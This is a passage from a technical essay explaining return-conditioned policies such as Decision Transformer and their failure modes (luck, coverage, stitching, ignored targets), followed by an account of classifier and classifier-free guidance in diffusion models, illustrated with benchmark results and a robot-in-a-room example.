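This is a search with a scoring function, but it only considers steps that are likely under the model. The gap by the wall has the highest return, but with a base probability of 1% it may never appear among the candidates. The return-to-go predictions also reflect how the original drivers continued rather than how the planner would, so Janner and colleagues treat them as a rough guide for the search. The same model can also plan toward a place if the goal state is put at the front of the sequence during training and planning. Every later prediction can then depend on the goal, which solves the problem that a left-to-right model picks the first turn before it reaches the ending.

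*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) keeps the target return but has the model generate it. The model predicts which returns are likely from the present situation, multiplies each probability by exp(κR), and samples a target in proportion to the results. A larger κ favors high returns more strongly. Training stays the same. With κ = 1, the robot at the start of the room would draw a target of −5 (67% of the time), −7 (26%) or −4 (7%). If its predictions match the data, it would never draw −3. It also draws a new target at every step. After bumping the chair, it would predict a return-to-go of −3 and use that, whereas Decision Transformer's subtraction would leave an impossible target of −1. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) describes the original as using a target specified by a human and the multi-game version as deriving the target from its own return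 prediction.

Chen and colleagues had tried something similar on the small problem of finding short paths through a 20-node network. They trained on 1,000 random walks and multiplied the model's return predictions by a prior that strongly favoured short paths. The generated paths came close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them were new combinations of pieces from different walks. In their main experiments, they set the targets by hand.

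*Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (2021) generalizes return-to-go to any statistic of the future trajectory. Its Categorical Decision Transformer takes a desired distribution over states, and its Bi-directional Decision Transformer imitates a single demonstration. A richer condition can distinguish between futures with the same return. In the room, a return of −7 may come from a calm detour or a fast drive into a chair. *The Quality-Diversity Transformer* (Macé, Pierrot and colleagues, 2023) gives a simulated robot either the position where it should finish or the fraction of time that each foot should touch the ground, so a user can request a gait as well as a result.

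### Results in 2021 and since

The main test of Decision Transformer in 2021 used D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. It covered three walking or running robots with three datasets each. One came from a mediocre policy, one came from the training history of such a policy, and one mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. Decision Transformer was compared mainly with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns deliberately pessimistic estimates of how good each action is. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9. Both were also tested on four Atari games, using only 1% of a game-playing agent's recorded experience as data. Decision Transformer scored higher than CQL in Breakout and Seaquest, slightly lower in Pong and far lower in Qbert, at 15.4 against 104.2.

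Decision Transformer outperformed CQL most clearly in a task with a long delay between action and reward. The agent could earn a reward at a door in the third room only if it had picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%.

Some of the targets in these experiments were unrealistic. For Qbert and Seaquest, Chen and colleagues set the target at about five times the highest return in the dataset, so it could work only as a general instruction to do well.

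The Decision Transformer paper also reports a control experiment that has turned out to be important, in which a model imitates only the best trajectories and receives no return input. This method succeeded 95.1% of the time in the Key-to-Door task and, using the best 10% of the data, roughly matched Decision Transformer on the robot tasks. It did much worse in Atari, where a tenth of an already small dataset was too little to learn from.

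In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) made this comparison on tasks where the whole reward arrives at the end. Filtered imitation, which amounts to an approximate quantilizer with q = 0.1, averaged 78.2 on D4RL against 75.4 for Decision Transformer and won on seven of nine datasets. On two robot-arm tasks, its average success rate was 89%, against 86% for Decision Transformer. These leads are small next to the variation between training runs, but filtered imitation used a network half the size and trained in about a third of the time. Omori and colleagues argue that when the reward only records success or failure, a return label only marks trajectories as good or bad, which a filter does as well. They did not test tasks with frequent rewards, for which they cite earlier work, including a 2024 comparison in which CQL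 beat Decision Transformer on the original D4RL data and lost to it on the robot-arm tasks.

One of their results favours return conditioning. Decision Transformer did slightly worse when they trained it only on the filtered data, averaging 72.9, which suggests that it learns something from poor trajectories. Return conditioning also lets the user choose a target return after training, whereas a filtered policy has only one level of performance.

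### The reward stays fixed

The user can choose only among levels of the reward used to label the training data, in this case seconds and bumps. To pursue a different reward with Decision Transformer, a programmer has to relabel every trajectory and retrain the network. A goal-conditioned model accepts new destinations without retraining. The Trajectory Transformer is more flexible because it predicts states, so a programmer could in principle rank its partial plans with a new reward function computed from those states.

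In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe this dependence on a task-specific reward as one of the main limits of return conditioning. Their model trains on trajectories without reward labels and conditions its actions on a predicted summary of the next few steps. They report better results on D4RL than existing Decision Transformer variants. Adapting the model to a new reward still requires more training. A second network learns to estimate how good each action is under the new reward, and its estimates adjust the policy while the robot gathers new experience.

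## When asking for a return produces it

Return-conditioned policies often miss their targets, for several unrelated reasons that need different remedies.

### Luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* illustrates the effect of chance with a one-move game. One of the player's three actions always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The data come from a player who chose at random, so each action makes up a third of the recordings.

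One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, because its losses are large. Suppose a user asks a return-conditioned model for a return of 1. Among the recordings with that return, two thirds show the safe action and one third show this gamble. A model that has learned the data perfectly will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its average return will be

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

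The safe action would have produced exactly the requested return every time. More data cannot help, because the model already has the correct conditional distribution.

Conditioning on an outcome also conditions on the chance events that led to it, as with the robot on the waxed floor. The gamble won every time in the recordings with a return of 1, but it wins only half the time in a new game.

Sometimes a different target avoids the problem. If one action always pays 0.9 and another pays 1 with a probability of 10%, a request for 1 leads to the second action and a request for 0.9 leads to the first. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed a case in which no target works. Suppose action A pays 1 with a probability of 90%, action B pays 1 with a probability of 10%, and both pay nothing otherwise. Only 10% of the recordings are of action A. Recordings in which A pays 1 then make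 up 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of the data, and recordings in which B pays 1 make up 0.9 × 0.1, also 9%. A model asked for 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. The only other return in the data is 0, and a model asked for 0 averages 0.11. Always choosing A would average 0.9.

Filtered imitation fails here too, because the winning recordings contain equal numbers of A and B.

### Labels that leave out luck

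*You Can't Count on Luck* proves that a return-conditioned model with unlimited data can reliably achieve an outcome only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. A trajectory's own return usually doesn't meet this condition, but the average return of all trajectories that show the same behaviour does.

The paper's method, ESPER, computes such averages and trains on them in three phases. First, one network assigns each recorded trajectory to a cluster, and a second network uses the cluster to predict the next state. Training adjusts the clusters to make those predictions worse, which removes information about luck. A single cluster would do this trivially, so the clusters must also help predict the actions. Second, another network estimates the average return of each cluster. Third, a Decision Transformer trains as usual, but with these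 averages as its labels. In the gambling game, every recording of the bad gamble ideally gets the label −2.5, including the ones that won. A request for 1 then matches only the safe action.

The paper tests ESPER on this game and two longer ones. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half the data come from a nearly perfect player and half from one that only stacks pieces on the right. In a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's highest average return, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is the value-based method from the original Decision Transformer comparison.

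| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful because the paper elsewhere puts the limit for return conditioning at 0.2, a win rate of 60%, and a simpler return-conditioned network reached 0.24. The result for 2048 is clearer. Users could set ESPER to win anywhere from 30% to 80% of its games, while the return-conditioned model won about 60% at best. Increasing the data from 5% of the recordings to all five million frames did not improve return conditioning, but it brought ESPER closer to its targets.

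ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. In a deterministic environment there is no luck to remove, so each trajectory ideally gets its own cluster and the method becomes ordinary return conditioning.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections to ESPER. ESPER removes luck in the transitions between states but not in the rewards, and it gives the same label to different behaviours with the same average return, so a network may blend them. The paper also identifies an error in the original proof. The corrected guarantee requires a policy that remembers the whole history.

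Their own method conditions the policy on a summary of each trajectory's future, learned by a network, instead of on the return. The training objective requires that the summary carry no information about the next reward or the next state once the history and the current action are known (zero conditional mutual information). The summary can still describe later actions, since the policy controls those.

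At run time, the program samples many summaries, predicts the average return of each, and gives the policy the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-N applied to conditioning signals rather than plans. Suppose one action returns 100 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 10. A return-conditioned model asked for 100 takes the first action, which returns 1 on average. Under Dichotomy of Control, the summary for that action has a predicted return of 1, so the program picks the summary for the other action. Yang and colleagues proved that the predicted average equals the real one if the data reflect the environment's true probabilities and training is perfect.

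Yang and colleagues tested Dichotomy of Control on the game with actions A and B, where it came close to the best possible average however rarely the better action appeared in the data. In FrozenLake, a grid world where the agent can slip sideways, it performed about as well as Decision Transformer when the data was good. With the worst data, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control learned reasonable policies. On simulated robots with noise added to their actions, Dichotomy of Control generally beat Decision Transformer, most clearly on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

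### Returns that the data rarely contain

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far the average achieved return can fall short of the requested one. It applies to a perfectly trained model with unlimited data:

shortfall ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

H is the number of steps in an episode, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Every action in every state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability that either differs is at most ε, which measures the environment's randomness. The data's coverage is measured by α, where at least a fraction α of the recorded behaviour from every starting state earned exactly the requested return. The target must also fall by each reward received, which Decision Transformer ensures by subtracting each reward from it.

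When ε is zero, the shortfall is zero for any return that the data contain from every start. A little randomness quickly weakens the guarantee. No return can exceed H, so a bound above H is useless. For an episode of 20 steps and a return that 1% of trajectories achieved, the bound is 40,800ε, which is below 20 only if ε is less than about one in 2,000. The real shortfall may be far smaller, but in some problems it is close to the bound. If the only available action gives a return of 1 with probability ε and the user asks for 1, then α equals ε, the bound is 1 + 2ε and the shortfall is 1 − ε.

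Poor coverage can ruin a policy even in a deterministic environment. In another example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, one action gives a reward of 1 at each step, but it appears only 10% of the time in the recorded behaviour. On the poor branch, the rewarded action gives 0.5 and appears 50% of the time. A return of 5 therefore takes five rewarded steps in a row on the good branch, with a probability of one in 100,000, or ten in a row on the poor branch, with a probability of about one in 1,000.

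A request for 5 thus sends the model to the poor branch, and larger requests favour that branch even more until they exceed H/2, its maximum return. (A request for 0 favours the good branch, but the model then gets no reward there.) Only a target above H/2 leads to good behaviour, and a dataset needs around 10^(H/2) trajectories to contain one such return, or ten billion for a 20-step episode.

Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it estimates the value of each action from its immediate reward and the value of the state that follows, so it needs recordings of the individual steps but not of a whole successful trajectory. Neither method's error bound clearly shrinks faster as the dataset grows. For return conditioning, part of the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving that part takes sixteen times as much data. The dynamic programming bound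 that Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare it with shrinks with the square root for a version that nobody can run efficiently, and with the fifth root for a practical one.

The choice of reward can determine how well the data cover good returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks on a plane with a goal region in the centre, then labelled the walks with three different rewards:

- With a reward of 1 inside the goal and −1 in a ring around it, most walks that reached the goal lost more in the ring than they gained, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive return.
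- With the ring removed, a positive return at least showed that a walk had reached the goal, but the models still struggled.
- With a reward that rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method based on dynamic programming.

Dynamic programming also has weaknesses. Decision Transformer outperformed the dynamic programming methods on a task where a simulated hand handles a pen, with only 25 human recordings. Those methods caught up on a similar dataset with 5,000 expert recordings.

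### Stitching

A return label describes a whole trajectory, so it may not show that the beginning of one recording would fit the end of another. An abstract example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues also works in the room with the table. Suppose the reward is now 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise. In one set of recordings, drivers start at the far wall. Half go to a corner of the table, and none reach the door. In another set, drivers start at that corner and go straight to the door.

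Dynamic programming finds the full route easily. The second set shows that the corner leads to a reward of 1, so the action that leads to the corner is also worth 1. But every recording from the far wall has a return of 0, so a request for 1 from there matches nothing in the data. A request for 0 takes the robot to the corner half the time, but its remaining target is then still 0, so it continues like the drivers who never reached the door.

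In theory, the user could raise the target to 1 at the corner. This would work for a network that receives only the target and the robot's current position. Decision Transformer also receives the robot's earlier positions, and the long context that helped so much in Atari hurts here because no recording that began at the far wall continued to the door.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues checked whether real networks would generalize past this problem. They built two datasets in which a moving point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. In the easier one, the typical behaviour from the start led towards the recordings that reached the goal. RvS, the plain two-layer network, did almost as well as dynamic programming on this dataset, while Decision Transformer failed completely. In the harder dataset, most of the recordings from the start went the wrong way, and RvS failed too. It had succeeded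 on the easier dataset by following typical behaviour rather than the target.

Some planners stitch by generating states, as Diffuser did when it joined straight paths into V shapes. Another remedy is to add a critic, a network that learns by dynamic programming to estimate the return that follows an action. Some variants of Decision Transformer use the critic to relabel the data. In the room, the critic would learn from the second set of recordings that the corner is worth 1, and the drives from the far wall to the corner would then start with a label of 1.

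*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares many of these variants. On two AntMaze datasets from medium-sized mazes, which require a lot of stitching, Decision Transformer scores 4.3 and 1.2 out of 100, and IQL scores 71.2 and 70.0. A variant with convolution layers, which process neighbouring time steps together, reaches 33.2 and 27.5 without a critic. QCS, a 2024 variant with a critic, reaches 81.6 and 79.5.

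Yang and Zhang also include two 2025 designs, Long-Short Decision Transformer and Decision Mixer, which change how the network combines recent and distant context. They average 82.0 and 84.9 across nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, compared with 76.2 for the original. Those averages don't isolate stitching, so some of the gain may have other causes. Dichotomy of Control handles luck well but, according to its paper, does not solve stitching.

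### Targets that models ignore

A model can also have suitable data and still respond only weakly to the requested return. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, wanted agents that perform at a chosen level, such as game opponents for beginners as well as experts. They trained Decision Transformer on the training history of a simulated four-legged robot and tracked the return-to-go over 100 episodes for each target. The return-to-go would have ended at zero if the robot had earned exactly the requested return. It ended far below zero for every target, so the robot consistently earned more than requested.

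Tanaka and colleagues attribute the neglect of the returns-to-go to the attention mechanism. In a transformer, each token collects information from the others in proportion to weights that add up to one. In the first layer, the token that predicts the next action put most of its weight on earlier states and very little on the returns-to-go, though attention weights in one layer are only indirect evidence of what influences the output. A likely reason for the neglect is that the history of states already shows how skilled the recorded behaviour is, so the return label adds little to the prediction of the next action.

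RADT tries to keep the network from neglecting returns by processing them separately from states and actions. One component can attend only to returns-to-go, so the network cannot give all its attention to states. A second component rescales and shifts each state and action vector by amounts that depend on the return-to-go at that step. Compared with Decision Transformer, RADT reduced the average gap between requested and achieved return by 54.9% on simulated robots and by 34.4% on Atari games.

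Yang and Zhang measured the gap with many more targets. They requested returns ranging from a random policy's (0 points) to an expert's (100 points), ran 30 episodes for each target, and calculated the root mean squared error in points. They also tested QT and QCS, two 2024 methods that train the policy with a critic's gradient, and their own method, Q-ALIGN DT. They used the same three kinds of dataset as the D4RL tests of Decision Transformer: mediocre, training history and mixed.

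| Error in points | Decision Transformer | RADT | QT | QCS | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 28.9 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 28.1 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 44.0 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, training history | 11.4 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 18.9 | 10.2 | 63.7 | 48.4 | 6.8 |
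| Average error, nine datasets | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 9.0 |
| Average performance, nine datasets | 76.2 | n/a | 89.8 | 90.3 | 95.2 |

On HalfCheetah, the target return gives the user almost no control over Decision Transformer. Its error is 29.2, while an agent that ignored the request and always achieved 43 points, roughly Decision Transformer's normal level on the mediocre data, would have an error of about 30. Yang and Zhang's curves of achieved against requested return also show several models barely responding to the target.

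Coverage explains part of this, because a single mediocre policy produces few returns far from its usual level. On the mixed data, an agent that could only switch between 43 and 93 points would have an error of about 19, close to the errors of Decision Transformer and RADT. But coverage can't explain all of it, because Decision Transformer's error is still 30.9 on a training history, which contains many levels of skill.

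RADT helps on most of the datasets and has the lowest error of all the methods on two of the three Hopper datasets. But on HalfCheetah's training history, its error of 50.2 is much higher than that of an agent with no control. Yang and Zhang trained the competing models themselves with the official code, and independent tests of RADT would be useful.

### Critics that raise the return and lose the level

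QT and QCS perform better than Decision Transformer at their best but follow requests less accurately. The reason is visible in QT's training objective, which has two parts:

‖π(s, R) − a‖² − ηQ(s, π(s, R))

Here π(s, R) is the action that the network chooses in state s for target R, a is the recorded action, Q is the critic's estimate and η is a weight. Training minimises the expression. The first part keeps the output close to the data for that target. The second rewards actions with a high estimated return, whatever R is, so the network gets the same push towards fast walking whether the request is for slow or fast walking. QT reaches 112.6 points on the mixed Walker2d data. An agent that scored 112.6 for every request would have an error of about 69, and QT's error is 63.7.

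Q-ALIGN DT uses the critic only to rank actions. During training, the program adds a random amount δ to every return-to-go in a recorded sequence, and the network predicts actions for both the original and the changed version. If δ is positive, the critic's estimate for the new action should be at least as high as for the old one, and if δ is negative, it should be no higher. When a pair is in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between the two estimates. When the order is right, the penalty is zero and the critic doesn't influence the network through that pair.

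To test how much this restraint matters, Yang and Zhang trained a version that also rewards the network for widening the difference between pairs already in the right order. Performance fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker2d, but hardly changed on HalfCheetah. Using only the order also makes the method robust to an inaccurate critic. When they added strong noise to the critic's estimates, performance on HalfCheetah fell only from 65.5 to 63.4.

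They also offer a theoretical reason for the better control. With ten actions and five possible targets, there are 100,000 ways to assign an action to each target in a given state. Only 2,002 never assign a worse action to a higher target. The finite-data bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues grows with the number of policies the network could represent, so ruling out most policies tightens the bound. This gives some intuition for the better control, but a tighter upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error will fall.

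The ordering alone cannot make achieved returns match requested ones. A model that delivered 60 points for a request of 20 and 70 for a request of 80 would still satisfy the ordering. The model has to learn to match the actual levels by imitating the labelled data. Other parts of the design also help. Without an added convolution layer, the average error on the three mediocre datasets rises from 9.2 to 14.2. If the critic stops learning after its initial training, the error rises to 28.0, mostly because robots asked for a low return often fall over early and earn close to nothing.

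Yang and Zhang also tested whether the HalfCheetah model could run at requested speeds. HalfCheetah's reward is mainly forward speed, so a return target corresponds roughly to a speed. Scores in this test are negative, and a score closer to zero means the actual speed was closer to the requested one. Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142.3 and Decision Transformer −764.6. Prompt-DT, a method trained for the speed task, averaged −188.4 without demonstrations and −38.6 when it was also given short expert examples.

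Yang and Zhang call this zero-shot transfer, which is a bit generous. They first tried 40 return targets at the lowest and highest speeds to find the ones that worked, then interpolated between them. With only five tries, the average was −158.5, still much better than any other return-conditioned model. A return target for 1,000 steps also doesn't specify when the robot should earn the reward, and the model sometimes delayed its faster running, though the speed test lasted only 200 steps.

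### Requests above anything in the data

A user who wants the best possible behaviour may ask for a higher return than any recording achieved. The theory of plain return conditioning does not cover such a request, because α is then zero and the bound is infinite. In both of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' stitching tests, a successful return was higher than any recorded from the starting position. The networks followed the typical behaviour for that position rather than using the higher number to work out a new route. This happened to help in one dataset but not in the other.

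Yang and Zhang prove that as the requested return grows without limit, Q-ALIGN DT chooses the action with the highest critic estimate. No recorded trajectory has such a return, so the imitation part of the objective no longer applies. The remaining part, the ordering, requires the action for the highest target to have an estimate at least as high as that of every action in the data. An idealized QT chooses the same action.

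An extreme request therefore turns the conditioned model into a search that maximizes an explicit scoring function. The proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state. Where actions are missing, a maximizer may exploit the critic's errors, just as a classical planner exploits errors in its dynamics model. Imitation and the network's tendency to generalize smoothly may keep the model closer to the data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

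Requesting high returns has worked well in simulation. On the mediocre HalfCheetah data, Q-ALIGN DT scores 65.3 points, against 42.6 for Decision Transformer. Much of the gain depends on how the critic learns. Its training targets come from actions the policy takes when its return-to-go is raised above the value in the data by an adjustable amount. On this dataset, a larger increase generally improved performance but made the achieved return follow the request slightly less closely. Yang and Zhang keep the increase moderate because very large values can push the policy outside the data and destabilize training.

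## Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Decision Transformer's target return often has too little effect on its actions, and diffusion models that generate images have a similar weakness. Given a label or text prompt, they often produce samples that don't match it closely enough, according to *Generative Models* (2026), although in principle they should draw from the matching conditional distribution. Image researchers responded by exaggerating the condition's influence during sampling, and diffusion planners use the same methods.

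### Bayes' rule for scores

Let c be the condition, x an array partway through denoising, and p_t the distribution of arrays at noise level t. Bayes' rule gives p_t(x | c) = p_t(x) · p_t(c | x) / p(c). In the gradient of the logarithm with respect to x, p(c) disappears because it doesn't depend on x:

∇ log p_t(x | c) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log p_t(c | x)

The left side is the conditional score, which a sampler needs to generate arrays that meet c. The first term on the right is the score that an ordinary diffusion model supplies. The second is the direction in which a small change to x would make c most rapidly more probable. Guidance multiplies this second term by the guidance scale γ:

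guided score = ∇ log p_t(x) + γ ∇ log p_t(c | x)

The sampler ignores the condition at γ = 0, uses the conditional score at γ = 1, and amplifies the condition's effect when γ > 1.

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) uses a one-dimensional example that also fits the robot. Drivers aim at different points c along the far wall, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The robot misses the chosen point by a random error that also has a variance of 1. The arrival points x have a variance of 2 across all drives and 1 across drives aimed at c = 0. If the aim points and errors are normally distributed, the unconditional score is −x/2 and the conditional score for c = 0 is −x, so the second term is −x/2. At x = 1 with γ = 3, the guided score is −0.5 + 3 × (−0.5) = −2, twice the conditional score.

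### Classifier guidance

Classifier guidance gets the second term from a separate network. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a diffusion model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also trained a classifier to recognize the class of an image from a noisy copy, at every noise level that the sampler passes through. Sampling then works as follows:

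1. Start with an array of pure noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to compute the mean μ and variance Σ of the next, slightly less noisy array.
3. Compute g, the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the wanted class.
4. Draw the next array from a normal distribution with mean μ + γΣg and variance Σ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.

Step 4 is an approximation. At γ = 1, the correct distribution for the next array is the diffusion model's normal distribution multiplied by the classifier's probability. Near μ, the logarithm of that probability is approximately linear with gradient g. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean by Σg and leaves its covariance unchanged. The approximation improves as the steps get smaller. For deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise, Dhariwal and Nichol add the gradient to the score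 directly.

If the networks were exact, a guidance scale of γ = 1 would be enough. When Dhariwal and Nichol tried this scale on a model trained without labels, the classifier gave the wanted class a probability of about 50%, but the images didn't look like that class. Raising γ to 10 increased the probability to nearly 100% and made the images much more convincing. Precision, a measure of realism, rose from 0.56 to 0.76, but recall, a measure of variety, fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

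The diffusion model needs no labels, so it doesn't have to be retrained when a user changes the classifier. But an ordinary image classifier won't work, because it wasn't trained on noisy images. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) also points out that a fixed list of classes cannot express a complex description.

The results also depend heavily on the classifier. In a two-class example from *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025), different classifiers produced entirely different denoising paths, and a linear classifier with a guidance scale of 1 sent a considerable share of samples to the wrong class. Guidance generally pushed samples away from the boundary where the classifier was uncertain.

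A classifier can also be too confident. If it is nearly certain of the class while the image is still half noise, its log-probability is almost flat and the guidance term vanishes. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that for the most confident quarter of samples, the classifier was almost certain through most of the sampling process. One of their remedies adds a penalty when the classifier's prediction moves too far from a smoothed target that gives every class some probability. They also avoid training a classifier on noisy images by giving an ordinary one the diffusion model's current prediction of the clean image. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, they report a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 2.13, compared with Dhariwal and Nichol's earlier 2.97. FID compares the statistics of generated and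 real images, and lower is better.

### Classifier-free guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol's method follows the gradient of a classifier, as an adversarial attack does, and the standard measures of image quality also rely on a classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, therefore asked whether the improvement came partly from fooling classifiers. Their alternative rearranges Bayes' rule:

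∇ log p_t(c | x) = ∇ log p_t(x | c) − ∇ log p_t(x)

The right side needs only a conditional and an unconditional diffusion model, and one network can be both. For each training step, the program:

1. draws an example and its label from the data,
2. replaces the label with an empty one some of the time,
3. adds noise to the example and trains the network to predict that noise.

To generate a sample, the program starts from pure noise. At each denoising step it runs the network once with the wanted label and once with the empty label, then combines the two noise predictions:

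ε̃ = ε(x, empty) + γ [ε(x, c) − ε(x, empty)]

The sampler takes an ordinary denoising step with ε̃ in place of the usual prediction. This works because the predicted noise estimates the score times a negative factor that depends only on the noise level. When γ is above 1, ε̃ lies beyond the conditional prediction on the line from the unconditional prediction through the conditional one.

The change to training is about one line of code. Dropping the label 10% or 20% of the time worked equally well, but 50% was worse. The user can change γ and the label after training, but not the kind of label.

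On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, Ho and Salimans measured an FID of 7.27 at γ = 1, 2.43 at γ = 1.3 and 21.53 at γ = 5. FID reflects both realism and variety, so it is best at a moderate γ. The Inception score, which is high when a classifier recognizes the images confidently, rose with γ from 82 to 421. Running the network twice per step doubles the computation. With half as many steps to compensate, the best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than that of classifier guidance.

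Ho and Salimans argue that these improvements cannot come from attacking a classifier. The difference between the two predictions would be a classifier's gradient if the scores were exact, but when the predictions are learned, it is generally not the gradient of any function, because the network is not constrained to make it one.

### Converting the guidance scales

Published guidance scales can differ by one for the same strength of guidance because p(x | c) already contains one factor of p(c | x). Guiding a conditional model with strength s therefore corresponds to guiding an unconditional model with strength s + 1.

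| How the guided score is written | Plain conditioning | γ |
|---|---|---|
| unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional) | s = 1 | s |
| (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional | w = 0 | 1 + w |
| unconditional + s × classifier gradient | s = 1 | s |
| conditional + s × classifier gradient | s = 0 | 1 + s |

Ho and Salimans use the second form, and *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* uses the first. Dhariwal and Nichol use both forms with a classifier, so their "scale 1.0" means γ = 1 for a model without labels and γ = 2 for a model with labels. The equivalence is only theoretical. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the guided model with labels reached an FID of 4.59 at γ = 2, while the one without labels reached only 12.00 at γ = 10.

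### Guided samples and the tilted distribution

With exact scores and small enough steps, a guided sampler at γ = 1 draws from p(x | c). A common claim is that at larger γ it draws from

p(x | c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ), which is proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^γ

This would be the exponential tilt with log p(c | x) as the reward and λ = γ. If the claim were true, γ would mean exactly what λ means in the KL-penalty derivation. The guided score is the score of this distribution for clean samples, but denoising also requires the right score at every earlier noise level.

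To draw from the tilted distribution, a sampler needs the scores of that distribution after noise is added. Guidance instead adds noise to p(x) and p(x | c) first and then tilts, and the order matters. In the example with the far wall, take γ = 3 and noise with a variance of 2. Tilting the clean distribution gives a variance of 0.5, and the noise raises it to 2.5. In the other order, the noise raises the unconditional variance from 2 to 4 and the conditional variance from 1 to 3, and tilting then gives a variance of 1/(3/3 − 2/4) = 2. The correct score is −x/2.5, but the guided score is −x/2, which pulls noisy samples too hard towards the middle.

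These errors build up over the sampling process. Bradley and Nakkiran calculated the exact result for this example and found that it depends on the sampler:

| Variance of the samples | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, 2/(γ + 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Stochastic sampler, (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Deterministic sampler, 2^(1−γ) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

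At γ = 5, the tilted distribution is 0.22 nats from the conditional distribution, but the deterministic sampler's output is 0.92 nats away. Treating γ as the strength of a tilt therefore underestimates how far the samples move from the conditional distribution. The mismatch can also involve something other than width. In a second example, with two separate clusters, the deterministic sampler's output was lopsided.

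The two samplers behave similarly on real images, and Bradley and Nakkiran don't know why. A simulation with three clusters suggests that overlap between classes makes the samplers behave more alike.

### A predictor and a corrector

Although the stochastic sampler doesn't draw from the tilted distribution, Bradley and Nakkiran show that part of each step moves towards a related one. Write u for the unconditional score and v for the conditional score, both at the current noise level. A stochastic step moves the sample in proportion to the guided score, γv + (1 − γ)u, and adds fresh noise. A deterministic step towards the conditional distribution moves it in proportion to v/2. Subtracting the second movement from the first leaves

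½ [(2γ − 1)v + (2 − 2γ)u]

The expression in brackets is a guided score with 2γ − 1 in place of γ. Adding half a score and fresh noise is a step of Langevin dynamics, which converges to its target distribution if repeated often enough at a fixed noise level. In the limit of small steps, stochastic guidance therefore alternates between a predictor, which denoises towards the plain conditional distribution, and a corrector, which takes one Langevin step towards a noisy distribution tilted with an exponent of 2γ − 1.

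The sampler doesn't converge in one Langevin step, so its output isn't the tilt with exponent 2γ − 1 either, though it can be close. At γ = 5 in the far-wall example, that tilt has a variance of 0.20 and the sampler's output has a variance of 0.22.

This equivalence has been proved for any distribution, but only for the stochastic sampler, and the deterministic one is more common. Bradley and Nakkiran also tried the predictor-corrector method on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and judged the results by eye. At matching scales, the images looked about as strongly guided as those from ordinary guidance. Extra Langevin steps generally improved the images, sometimes even at γ = 1.

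### Samples at the edge of the class

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) studies a case where the tilted distribution is the same for every γ above zero. Suppose that every drive passes the centre of the table at a distance between 1 and 2 metres, half on the left and half on the right, and that the condition is "right". Right-hand drives meet the condition with probability 1 and left-hand drives with probability 0, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. But a strongly guided sampler produces drives that pass nearly 2 metres from the centre, as far as possible from the left-hand drives.

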